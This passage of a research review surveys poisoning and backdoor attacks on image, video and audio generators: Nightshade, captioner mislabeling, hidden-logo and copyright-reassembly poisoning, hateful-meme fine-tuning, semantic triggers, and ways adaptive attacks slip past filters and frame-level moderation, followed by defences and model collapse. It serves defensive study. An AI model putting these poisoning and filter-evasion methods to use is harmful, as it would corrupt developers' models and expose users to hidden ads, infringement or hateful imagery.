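Poison aimed at one word also affects words with similar meanings. After Shan and colleagues poisoned "dog", their model also failed on "puppy", "husky" and "wolf". In their tests on SDXL, an attack with 100 poisoned pictures succeeded 85% of the time on the poisoned concept, 76% on the concepts closest to it in meaning and 5% on unrelated concepts. With 300 pictures, the success rate rose to 96% on the closest concepts but was only 6% on unrelated ones. An attacker therefore doesn't have to guess the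 exact word a user will type. A developer who finds the poison also can't repair the damage by blocking only the poisoned word.

Attacks on many concepts at once do affect pictures of unrelated concepts. After 250 separate attacks, SDXL scored worse on standard quality measures than AttnGAN, an image generator from 2017. In *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), from the same University of Chicago laboratory as Nightshade, studied why this happens. They updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 picture-caption pairs, with 40 poisoned pictures per concept, then asked it for pictures of 1,000 common things. They scored the results with CLIP, an open model that rates how well a picture matches a text, and set the pass mark so that 90% of the clean model's pictures would pass.

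| Concepts poisoned | Poison as a share of the update | Pictures that match the prompt, dirty-label poison | Pictures that match the prompt, clean-label poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 8% | 65% | 73% |
| 250 | 20% | 43% | 62% |
| 500 | 40% | 36% | 57% |

The decline was gradual, and unpoisoned concepts degraded about as much as poisoned ones. Models also failed in different ways. With 250 concepts under dirty-label attack, 81% of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures still matched the prompt, but the share that passed an automatic test of visual quality fell from 95% to 28%.

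Ding and colleagues trace the collapse to cross-attention, the part of the model that links words to regions of the picture. If one attack teaches the model that "bird" means chandelier, cross-attention can learn the false link without much effect on other words. Hundreds of attacks tie each word to several kinds of picture, and many of those pictures are also tied to other words. The model then learns a weighted average of the conflicting pictures, which may not resemble anything. The researchers prove that a mathematical measure of this difficulty rises with the number of poisoned concepts. They only conjecture that a model collapses once the difficulty exceeds its capacity, and their theory can't predict where that limit lies.

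Making a model collapse takes many more poisoned pictures than changing one concept. In the row for 250 concepts, each concept takes only 40 pictures, but together they make up a fifth of the update. Older poisoning attacks on classifiers required the same share. For a studio that fine-tunes on a few thousand pictures, a fifth is a few hundred files, which could come from one careless supplier. For a developer training on 800 million pictures, it would be 160 million, if success depends on the share of poisoned pictures rather than their number.

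### When the captioner writes the wrong caption

Machine captioning stops the crude attack by replacing the wrong caption with a correct one. Nightshade still works because its perturbation targets the image model's feature extractor, not the captioner's. In tests by Shan and colleagues, a captioner usually described a poisoned dog picture as a dog, which is the caption the attacker wants. Replacing all the captions hardly reduced the attack's success.

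Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, attacked the captioner instead. Suppose again that the attacker wants a model to draw statues when asked for cats. They post statue pictures that the captioner describes as cats, whereas with Nightshade they would post cat pictures that the image model processes as statues. The developer's own software then pairs the statue with the caption "cat", producing a dirty-label example. The optimisation has the same form as Nightshade's, but $F$ is now the captioner's feature extractor, and the attack changes each colour value by at most 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255.

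Wu and colleagues surveyed 13 image models to find out how many developers rely on captioners. The developers of three models, SDXL, Lumina-T2X and FLUX, had published nothing about their training data or captions. Nine of the other ten used pictures from the internet. All eight documented models from DALL-E 3 (2023) onwards used machine-written captions. OpenAI and Google used their own captioners, but the developers of the other six models used ones that anyone can download. An attacker can therefore prepare poison with the same captioner that the developer will use.

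The researchers tested three open captioners, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM. They counted an attack as successful if the caption named the false object, left out the real one and matched a picture of the false object better. The attack succeeded 71% to 73% of the time on LAION-Aesthetic pictures and 89% to 93% of the time on a collection of detailed photographs, perhaps because a perturbation is easier to hide in a busy photograph than in a picture of an object on a white background. Asking for shorter or longer captions made little difference.

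They then trained image models on the miscaptioned pictures. Poisoning counted as successful if the classifier did not recognise the requested object in the output, which happened 9% of the time with a clean Stable Diffusion 2.1. After poisoning, the rate was 95% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 94% for SDXL and 99% for FLUX. The generated pictures often showed the attacker's chosen object. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, success depended on the number of miscaptioned pictures per concept as follows:

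| Miscaptioned pictures per concept | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning success | 9% | 58% | 82% | 87% | 89% | 95% |

These conditions favoured the attacker. The team poisoned 25 concepts at once with 125 pictures each, so a quarter of the 12,500 training pairs were poisoned, and they used only pictures that had already fooled the captioner. But a test closer to real pretraining gave a similar result. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, 2.5% of them poisoned, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time. They could do only one such run, which took ten days.

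On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the altered pictures worked better than ordinary pictures with deliberately wrong captions, which succeeded 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that the perturbation increases the model's error on each example, so that training changes the weights more. On FLUX, the altered pictures had no advantage because ordinary mislabelled pictures already succeeded every time.

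### Attacks on commercial captioners

An attacker who can't download the captioner has a harder task. Poison made for one captioner fooled others less than 1% of the time. Wu and colleagues then optimised each perturbation against eight open image encoders at once, hoping that a perturbation that misled all eight would also mislead others. Without access to the target captioner, they fooled LLaVA 73% of the time and BLIP-3 81%, but CogVLM only 19%.

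The attack fooled Microsoft's commercial captioner on 42% of pictures and Google's on 45%. The paper's headline figure of over 73% comes from the next stage, in which the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on pictures that had fooled the captioners. Poisoning succeeded 82% of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's. These tests covered four pairs of concepts. The poisoned image models were the researchers' own copies, not Microsoft or Google products.

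The lower rate of 42% to 45% would not hold back an attacker much, because they can check each picture before posting it. They would need to prepare about 300 pictures to get 125 successful ones. Wu and colleagues used five queries per picture, so the checking would cost about $1 at Microsoft's price of $0.60 per thousand captions, or $2 at Google's price of $1.50. So few queries would also be hard to notice, since existing detectors look for the thousands of similar queries that older attacks needed.

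All these captioners date from 2024 or earlier. Wu and colleagues did not test GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-VL, which captioned the training pictures for the newer models Lens and Nemotron, so the 2025 success rates may not apply to these two captioners. Qwen3-VL is open, so an attacker would have the access that the stronger version of the attack requires.

### Which defences work, and what they cost

A developer can disrupt the perturbation by sending the captioner a slightly degraded copy of each picture, then training on the original with the resulting caption. This takes almost no extra work and works well against the basic attack. Wu and colleagues then built an adaptive attack, which prepares each picture to survive JPEG compression and to score well on a check of whether the picture and caption match.

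| Treatment before captioning | Pictures miscaptioned, basic attack | Pictures miscaptioned, adaptive attack | Poisoning success, basic attack | Poisoning success, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Blur | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Added noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

The adaptive attack also got past blur and noise, although the researchers had not designed it for them.

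Filters that remove suspicious pairs after captioning gave a similar result. The researchers set each filter to block 5% of good pairs. A picture-quality filter missed 94% of the poisoned pairs and a caption-quality filter missed 99%, because the pictures look fine and the captions are fluent. A filter that removes examples on which the image model makes large errors missed 55%. A filter that uses CLIP to check whether the picture and caption match caught all of the basic poison but missed 94% of the adaptive kind. It also missed 87% of the pictures from the black-box version of the attack, even though no one had tuned that version against it.

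The adaptive attacker in these tests knew the developer's exact defences and settings. Real attackers may know less, and a developer can change the compression settings or use a private model to compare pictures with captions. But the results show that developers cannot rely on one standard, publicly known filter.

DiffPure, a stronger defence, adds noise to each picture and then reconstructs it with a diffusion model, which removes most perturbations. It cut the adaptive attack's miscaptioning rate to 1.7%. But the reconstruction also removes real detail, which made the captions of clean pictures worse. Their average CLIP score against the original pictures fell from 0.31 to 0.24. Developers commonly discard pairs that score below 0.2, which would remove more than a quarter of this training set. When Wu and colleagues trained a model on captions of this quality, without any poisoned pictures,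 and prompted it for two small birds on rocks by the sea, it generated a picture without birds.

DiffPure is also slow. Purifying 50,000 pictures took more than 26 days on one graphics card. At that speed, purifying 800 million pictures would take over a year on a thousand such cards. The card was an older model, and the team used the purifier's original settings, so a developer today could probably improve both speed and quality, though it is unclear by how much.

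Some developers already use several captioners and choose among their captions, as Nvidia did for its SANA model. With three captioners and software that always took the caption with the best CLIP score, the adaptive attack caused 99% of pictures to be miscaptioned, because it had been built to score well, and poisoning succeeded 84% of the time. When the software chose more randomly, miscaptioning fell to 38%, but poisoning still succeeded 60% of the time.

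A small studio could have a person check all 2,000 pictures in its archive against their captions in a day or two. The researchers considered this defence impractical for millions of pictures. It would catch obvious errors, such as a statue captioned "cat", but not Nightshade, because its captions are correct.

### Does poison made for one model work on another?

An attacker who posts pictures on the web doesn't know which image models will train on them, so Nightshade's usefulness depends on whether poison prepared with one model works on others. The laboratory's own papers disagree about this. Shan and colleagues prepared poison with each of their four models and tested it on the other three, where it succeeded between 72% and 90% of the time. Two years later, Wu and colleagues, including Shan, wrote that clean-label poison made for one model would probably have little effect on others,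 because the attacker must know the feature space of the model being trained. They reported no new experiment to test this.

Both could be right about different models. Ding and colleagues note that the Stable Diffusion 1 models all use the same image compressor, that the Stable Diffusion 2 models share an encoder, and that SDXL has a retrained compressor of the same design. Poison aimed at one of these models may work on another because the component it targets has hardly changed. This can't explain every case, because the poison also transferred to DeepFloyd, which works directly on pixels. Newer image models often have quite different compressors, and Shan and colleagues did not test any of these models in 2023.

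Evidence from related attacks favours the more cautious view. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) reports that poison made with Stable Diffusion 1.5 had only a weak effect on SDXL, though that poison was made for a different purpose, to stop people from teaching a finished model a new subject from a few pictures. In *Customization under Fire* (2026), Chen, He and colleagues adapted Nightshade and the captioner attack to the training of LoRA plugins, using 50 pictures, ten of them poisoned. In the test where the attacks did best, Nightshade succeeded 6% of the time and the captioner attack 7.4%, against 4% for an unpoisoned plugin. Chen and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't direct. Both attacks were designed for training a whole model on far more data, and ten poisoned pictures is a small dose. Still, this is one of the few tests of either attack by an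 outside group, and it found almost no effect.

The captioner attack largely avoids the problem of transfer between image models. Once the captioner has labeled a picture of a statue "cat", the example is wrong for any model that trains on it, which is why the same pictures worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX. The attack does have to transfer between captioners, and its success there ranged from 19% to 81% even with the improved method.

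There is no public evidence that either attack has damaged a commercial image generator in use. Researchers trained every poisoned model in these papers themselves. Artists have had the means to try. The University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025) reports that Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that protects an artist's style, have together had almost nine million downloads, and that both have weaknesses. But the download count doesn't show how many poisoned pictures artists posted, or whether any reached a training set. Companies that found a corrupted concept before release could restore an earlier copy of the model without telling anyone, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that nothing has happened. When Wu and colleagues sent their findings to Microsoft, the company replied that the work had no security impact.

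## Can poisoned data make a model add logos, copied works or unsafe images unasked?

Researchers have made image models add brand logos, near-copies of protected pictures and hateful cartoons that the prompt didn't ask for. These additions are harder to notice than a model drawing cats when asked for dogs, because the model still follows the prompt. If it draws a dog correctly but puts a shoe company's logo on the collar, its quality scores barely change. Some experiments assume an attacker who can only publish training pictures, while others assume one who runs the training or edits the finished model's weights.

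### Logos that appear without a trigger

*Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls only a dataset. In its scenario, a company hides its logo in attractive pictures and uploads them to a sharing site, where other people download them to fine-tune their own models. The captions never mention the logo.

The researchers first demonstrated the underlying effect by fine-tuning SDXL on pictures of one toy in many places and styles, with captions that never mentioned the toy. When they asked for "a cozy campfire scene" and other ordinary subjects, the toy appeared in every picture. Captions normally let a model connect words to parts of a picture. An object that is in every training picture but never named in a caption isn't connected to any word, so the model probably learns it as something that pictures usually contain.

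To hide a logo, the attack software lightly edits each picture until the logo appears in a plausible place, such as on a backpack, and then redraws that spot in the picture's own style. Volunteers checked 25 altered and 25 original pictures and rejected few of the altered ones. GPT-4o rejected slightly more altered pictures than the volunteers did, but not many more than the number of originals it wrongly rejected. Both easily spotted logos that the researchers had simply pasted on.

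Jang and colleagues then fine-tuned SDXL on two collections, one of Midjourney pictures and one of tarot cards, using eight invented logos. They generated 100 pictures from varied prompts and counted those in which software recognised the logo. With the Midjourney pictures, they also tested two triggers, the phrase "4K, high quality", which many people add to prompts, and the word "backpack", for which they put the logo only in pictures of backpacks.

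| Training pictures with the logo | Midjourney, no trigger | Tarot, no trigger | "4K, high quality" | "Backpack" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | – | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | – | – | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | – | – | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% | – | – |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% | – | – |

Without a trigger, the attack is weak unless a large part of the collection carries the logo, so it suits someone who publishes a whole dataset better than someone who slips a few pictures into someone else's dataset. With a trigger, adding the logo to 5% of the pictures worked as well as adding it to all of them without one. This fits the earlier finding that an attacker has to outweigh only the pictures that share a word.

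The side effects were small. The score for how well pictures matched their prompts fell from 0.314 to 0.313, and the tarot model's style score fell from 0.880 to 0.872. The attack also worked on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, because the logo is visible in the training pictures and doesn't depend on any one model's internals. A second model trained on the first one's output also produced the logo.

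An advertiser who wants people to see the logo can't hide the poisoning for long, because users will become suspicious when a model puts the same unknown emblem on every second picture. Repetition can also expose the logos in the dataset. GPT-4o missed them in single pictures but noticed the repetition when the researchers showed it several pictures together.

### Reassembling a protected picture

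*The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes SilentBadDiffusion, an attack designed to make a model reproduce a copyrighted picture even if the developer has removed every copy of it from the training data. The hypothetical attacker owns the copyright and wants evidence for a lawsuit against the developer. Like the logo attacker, this one supplies training data but has no part in the training.

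The attack software divides the protected picture into about five elements and gives each a descriptive phrase. An image generator then creates new scenes around each element separately, and each scene's caption includes the phrase for its element. The software discards any scene that looks too much like the original picture. During training, the model learns to associate each phrase with its element. A prompt that contains all the phrases then leads the model to put the elements back together.

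The researchers measured copying with SSCD, a program that scores how similar two pictures are, and counted a score above 0.5 as infringement. The closest poisoned pictures averaged about 0.44, less than the most similar picture in the clean data, so a search for copies would not single them out. In the main tests, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on small clean sets, attacked 20 protected pictures one at a time, and generated 100 images from each trigger prompt. When poison made up 5% of the data, 9% of the images counted as infringing in a test with Pokémon drawings and 17% in one with Midjourney pictures. At 15%, the rates were 37% and 55%. On ordinary prompts, the poisoned models scored about as well as models fine-tuned on clean data.

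The effect was weaker when there were more clean pictures. The next table combines two of the paper's experiments, one that added clean pictures and one that removed poisoned ones.

| Share of poison | Poisoned pictures | Clean pictures | Infringing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.34% | 118 | 5,000 | 25.2% |
| 1.19% | 118 | 10,000 | 15.7% |
| 0.60% | 59 | 10,000 | 6.9% |
| 0.40% | 118 | 30,000 | 4.6% |
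| 0.36% | 36 | 10,000 | 3.7% |
| 0.20% | 118 | 60,000 | 1.1% |
| 0.06% | 6 | 10,000 | 0% |

Unlike the success of the text backdoors, the infringement rate follows the share of poisoned pictures in the dataset, not their number. The rate was almost the same with 118 poisoned pictures among 30,000 as with 36 among 10,000, which are nearly equal shares. If the pattern in the table continued, an attacker would need about 1.6 million pictures to poison 0.2% of a dataset the size of the one behind Lens. The attack is therefore mainly a danger to people who fine-tune on small collections.

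Even at a rate of 1.1%, a claimant can generate hundreds of images to find the one good copy they need. That copy might not win a lawsuit, since an SSCD score is not a legal test and a court might look unfavorably on a claimant who had planted the material.

Buying expired domains, the delivery route the researchers suggest, would let an attacker replace pictures but not captions, and SilentBadDiffusion depends on the wording of the captions. The attacker would instead have to publish new web pages or a complete dataset and hope that the developer kept the captions. If the developer replaced them with machine-written ones, those might describe the pieces in similar words, but the attacker couldn't count on it.

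The paper's title comes from a comparison of five releases of Stable Diffusion. With 10% poisoned data in the Pokémon test, the infringement rate rose from 8.6% for version 1.1 to 32.9% for version 1.4, then fell slightly to 31.4% for version 1.5. The proposed explanation is that better models are better at combining several elements of a prompt in one picture, which the attack exploits. This is plausible for newer generators too, but five versions of one model are weak evidence for a general rule.

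### Hateful pictures from harmless prompts

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, assume a much more powerful attacker. This attacker runs the fine-tuning, either as a hired contractor or as someone who uploads a finished model for others to use. The researchers paired four hateful internet memes, among them an antisemitic caricature, with the caption "a photo of a cat" and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on only these pairs.

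Between 5 and 20 pictures were enough, depending on the meme. The researchers measured the average similarity between the model's "cat" pictures and the meme, on a scale from 0 to 100%, rather than a success rate in the usual sense. After five pictures, similarity was 77% for the caricature and 53% for a cartoon frog used by extremists, and the frog pictures still contained recognisable cats. The attack needed fewer pictures when the prompt already resembled the target. With "cartoon frog" as the poisoned phrase, five pictures gave 85%.

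Memes are a good choice for an attacker because safety software is bad at detecting them. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker classifies the frog as safe. A classifier that recognises more than 90% of unsafe images in general is only 44% accurate on hateful memes.

But the attack was easy to detect. After training on 20 pictures of the caricature captioned as cats, the model also drew the caricature when asked for a dog, a truck or an airplane. The closer the model's own pictures of a thing were to its pictures of cats, the stronger the effect. The model's FID, a measure of how far its output differs from real photographs, worsened from 40 to 92, which any buyer who ran a routine quality test would have noticed.

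Nightshade, by contrast, hardly affected unrelated concepts. This is probably because the models it poisoned also trained on many thousands of clean pictures, which preserved what they had learned about other words. The meme experiment used no clean pictures. A further test by Wu, Yu and colleagues supports this explanation. Adding a single correctly captioned photograph of a dog to the 20 memes made the previously obvious attack fairly hard to notice. The model went back to drawing dogs, trucks and airplanes properly, and its FID fell to 49. The prompt "cat" still produced the caricature, though with slightly less resemblance.

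### Triggers made of meaning

Most early backdoors in image models used an odd word or character as the trigger. This keeps ordinary users from setting off the backdoor by accident, but a defender can look for such triggers by testing candidate words one at a time. Some later attacks used a particular sentence structure as the trigger, which can fail if a user rephrases the prompt.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, made the trigger a situation. In their main example, it is a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, in whatever words the user chooses. This is not data poisoning, because the attacker edits the weights of a finished model directly. The edits change how cross-attention links words to the picture. Let $c_i$ be the numerical form of the $i$-th way of wording the trigger, $c^*$ that of the prompt for the attacker's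 picture, and $r_j$ that of a fragment of the trigger. $W_0$ is one of the original cross-attention matrices and $W$ the edited version. In simplified form, the attack minimises

$$\sum_i \|Wc_i - W_0c^*\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j \|Wr_j - W_0r_j\|^2$$

The first term makes the edited model process the trigger as the original model would have processed the attacker's prompt. The second keeps the model's handling of individual parts of the trigger, such as a cat without a butterfly, unchanged.

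The researchers used 11 wordings to plant the backdoor and tested it on 100 new ones written by GPT-5. The attack succeeded on all 100 in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and its average success rate across five triggers was above 99% on both that model and SDXL. Incomplete descriptions also set off the backdoor about 80% of the time without the second term. Adding the term cut the overall rate to 3% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6% on SDXL.

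Some incomplete triggers activated the backdoor more often than those averages suggest. On SDXL, prompts that left out the cat but kept the rest activated it 38% of the time, and prompts without the garden did so 30% of the time. Because the trigger is made of ordinary concepts, people will type similar prompts and can activate the backdoor by accident.

How well the attack evaded detectors also depended on the number of objects in the target picture. With several objects, four detection methods flagged between 2% and 26% of triggered prompts, hardly more than the 5% to 19% they flagged on a clean model. With a single object, two of the methods caught 98% and 100% of triggered prompts. The attack works in both cases, so this difference can't be seen in its success rate.

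### How a successful backdoor gives itself away

Researchers measure attack success rate on prompts that contain the trigger. Users and quality testers mostly type other prompts, and an attack can degrade the outputs from those even when its success rate is nearly 100%.

This becomes a serious problem when several people tamper with the same model, as can happen when users repeatedly modify and reupload shared models. In *Awakening the Hydra*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated eight attackers who modified Stable Diffusion 1.5 one after another and planted 500 backdoors in total. Each backdoor replaced one concept with another when the prompt included a rare trigger word, so that "sunglass" plus the trigger produced a sandwich. When all eight used a version of Nightshade, human judges found the attacker's object in 87% of triggered pictures. But only 59% of pictures from ordinary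 prompts still matched the request, down from 100% for the clean model, so anyone trying out the model would have found it poor.

The researchers' own method, Hydra, scored 97.5% on triggered prompts and 96.6% on ordinary ones. It searches for trigger words that disturb other concepts as little as possible, and trains the model on harmless prompts that contain a trigger, so that the trigger alone does nothing. Like the previous attack, it requires control of the weights. The comparisons are less reliable than the headline figure. The paper gives identical results for a rival method, EvilEdit, on three different test sets. On one of those sets, Hydra's score on ordinary prompts rises from 62.5% with 50 backdoors to 91.6% with 500, when one would expect it to fall.

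A model can also pass a general quality test and still fail badly at one type of request. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) examines backdoors in the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers for the image generator. It tested an existing attack called Rickrolling, which retrains the encoder so that a special character makes pictures black and white. The attack worked, but when users asked for "a black and white photo of a cat" without the special character, the tampered model sometimes drew the cat in colour.

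To measure the damage, Chen and Zhu compared the numbers that the clean and the tampered encoder produced for the same prompt. Their drift score is

$$1-\cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x),\,f_{\text{backdoored}}(x)\big)$$

which is 0 if the two encoders place prompt $x$ in the same direction. They tested 120 prompts for black-and-white pictures and 120 similar prompts that asked only for a photo or an image. None contained the trigger. The average drift was more than nine times as large for the black-and-white prompts.

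Earlier work had reported that Rickrolling reduced the match between prompts and pictures only slightly, from about 0.30 to 0.28. That average came from general captions, very few of which ask for black and white. On prompts that do, the score dropped by as much as 0.10, or a third. Chen and Zhu attribute this to the attack pulling triggered prompts towards the target style while trying to keep ordinary prompts in place. They say this stretches the region around the target, which exaggerates the effects of small differences in wording there.

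The damage depended on what the attacker targeted. For a backdoor that produced dogs, the researchers found no significant loss of quality across dog-related prompts as a group, though the worst-affected of these lost somewhat more quality than the worst-affected unrelated prompts. An attack that changed only the encoder's representation of one new word had almost no effect on other prompts.

### Video, speech and music

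The best-tested attack on a video generator is *BadVideo* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which assumes that a company hires a dishonest outside party to fine-tune its model. The attacker adds a trigger to 200 of the 1,000 fine-tuning captions and replaces the corresponding clips.

A text prompt leaves most of a video unspecified, and the altered clips exploit this. If a user asks for a man loading strawberries into a car, for example, the model has to invent the street behind him. In one version of the attack, a billboard on that street gradually changes from a political message to an insult. Another version splits an obscene word between frames, so that neither half is offensive on its own. In a third, the mood of the scene slowly becomes sinister.

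The researchers tested two open models, LaVie and Open-Sora 1.2. Volunteers watched 100 of the triggered videos and found the attacker's content in 90% to 92% of those from LaVie and 80% to 94% of those from Open-Sora, depending on the version. Ordinary prompts produced videos of roughly normal quality. Between 71% and 76% of triggered videos still showed what the user had requested, compared with 90% for a cleanly fine-tuned Open-Sora model, so in Open-Sora the added content often displaced some of the requested content. The attack's success rate stayed above 80% after further fine-tuning on clean videos.

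Spreading the content over time defeats moderation that looks at single frames. Two specialised safety models caught none of the videos. GPT-4o caught 12%, and 52% when the researchers gave it all 16 frames and a warning that harmful material might unfold gradually. Checking for things the prompt hadn't mentioned did not distinguish poisoned videos from clean ones. It flagged 18% of the poisoned videos and 22% of the clean ones, because every generated video contains things nobody asked for. *BadAction* (2026) extends backdoors to interactive video, where the trigger is a user's control action, such as a movement command, instead of a word.

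There is much less evidence on speech. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) describes poisoned fine-tuning data that make a text-to-speech model change its speaking style when certain phrases appear in the script. This lets an attacker recognise the model on a leaderboard where people vote on unnamed systems. The same mechanism could presumably make a narrator sound bored whenever the script names a certain product, but there seems to be no published test of this. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) tests speech models, but on tasks like transcribing speech and recognising emotion, not on producing a voice.

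No one appears to have published an attack on the training data of a music generator either. The nearest result is an attack on a music system that looks up descriptions of existing music to expand a short request. In *Mental Damage*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added false descriptions to the system's collection. Each began with a phrase like "calm study music", which led the system to select it, and then described sounds typical of horror films, such as slow pulsing drones. The generator, MusicGen, then produced music that was about twice as similar to the attacker's chosen style as before but still roughly fitted the original request. The attack did not change the generator, so removing the false descriptions would end it.

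### Consequences for a studio

Suppose the advertising studio fine-tunes its image model on a downloaded collection in which a quarter of the pictures contain a hidden logo. At the 10.5% rate that Jang and colleagues measured, about four pictures in a campaign of 40 would include the logo, and the chance that none did would be about 1%. If the logo belonged to a client's competitor, the studio would be delivering undisclosed advertising for that competitor. A reviewer who approves pictures one at a time may well miss a small logo on a mug, but would have a good chance of seeing it repeat with all 40 side by side. If the trigger were "4K, high quality", designers would set off the attack by typing the phrase out of habit.

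Accidental infringement through SilentBadDiffusion is less likely, because a designer would have to type all the descriptive phrases in one prompt. A studio that lets clients or the public enter prompts is more exposed, because the copyright owner can enter the trigger. The attack also works best on small fine-tuning sets like the studio's. Poisoning 15% of a 2,000-picture set takes 300 pictures.

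Other backdoors would mostly leave the studio with unusable work. A backdoored text encoder could spoil a black-and-white campaign without affecting other work, and the designers would probably blame their prompts. A hateful meme in an advertisement would be far worse, and the studio could not rely on an automatic safety filter to catch it. For video, someone would have to watch the whole clip, since a few still frames may look harmless.

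A designer may save rejected pictures that contain the logo in the studio's archive. If the studio later fine-tunes another model on that archive, the new model can learn the logo too, even if the studio no longer has the original download.

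## What goes wrong when the data are faulty but nobody is attacking?

A studio can damage its own work, even if nobody has tampered with a file, by saving its image model's pictures in its archive and fine-tuning the next model on that archive. Illegal pictures, bad captions and out-of-date documents also enter the pipeline by the routes an attacker would use. Several of these faults have turned up in products and public datasets, but most of the attacks described so far have happened only in laboratories.

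### Training on AI output

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when each model learns from the output of the one before. Rare things disappear first, and in later rounds the output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data. This is called model collapse. Its main cause is chance, because a finite sample can leave out something rare, and the next model then can't learn it.

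Suppose an archive holds 1,000 pictures and a model learns exactly how common each subject is. The model then generates 1,000 new pictures, which replace the archive and are used to train the next model. A subject with a single picture in the original archive has a chance of $(1-1/1000)^{1000}$, or 37%, of being absent from the new set, and once absent it never returns.

| Pictures of the subject in the original 1,000 | Chance it is gone after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
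|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 3% |

If 100 subjects started with one picture each, about 16 would remain after ten rounds. The archive would still hold 100 pictures, an average of about six per remaining subject. Real models do worse because they also make errors in learning how often each subject appears, and these errors build up over the rounds.

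Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. When given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Later models mostly produced more predictable text, along with some errors that the first model would never have made. But when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, performance fell only slightly.

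The usual reply is that nobody deletes the web each time a developer trains a model. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data with adding to them. They trained a series of small language models on simple children's stories. Error rose from round to round when each model's output replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when the output joined the earlier data. They also proved a version of this for linear regression. If $e$ is the error after one round, replacement gives an error of $ne$ after $n$ rounds, while accumulation gives at most

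$$e\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right)<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\,e\approx 1.64e$$

After ten rounds, that is $10e$ compared with at most $1.55e$. Each new batch is a smaller share of the growing dataset, so its errors have less effect.

Their image experiment was less reassuring. It used 200,000 photographs of faces and a variational autoencoder, an older type of image generator. Error kept rising even with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses and accessories.

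Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, a face generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who reserve the word for error that keeps growing, took the same graph as evidence that accumulation works. Schaeffer, who also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, concludes with his *Position* co-authors that synthetic data on the web are unlikely to make leading models useless. They expect models to lose rare cases, but say it's unclear how many or how fast.

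Later experiments mostly support this view. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models, each for a single round. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third AI-rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Models trained only on textbook-style passages that an AI had written from scratch did notably worse. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports performance within 3% of the baseline when up to 20% of the data were synthetic. For images, *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) describes a diffusion model of handwritten digits that kept improving from round to round even though real pictures made up less than half of each training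 set.

However, average scores can hide the loss of rare cases. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained a small generator of clothing pictures for six rounds, adding random disturbances to some of its output between rounds. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the pictures as bags, so bags seemed well represented. But the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share, and borderline pictures had taken their place. A studio that only counts how many of its pictures show a client's product could miss the same change.

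Developers will find it increasingly hard to avoid AI output in new web data. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that this share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. The share was 27.5% on the least-connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the best-connected ones. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the proposed remedies for model collapse assume that the developer controls the training loop, knows which model produced the data or has labels for them. A developer who scrapes the web may have none of these. A studio controls its own loop, so it can mark generated files when it saves them and keep the original photographs in every training set.

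### Illegal and unlicensed pictures

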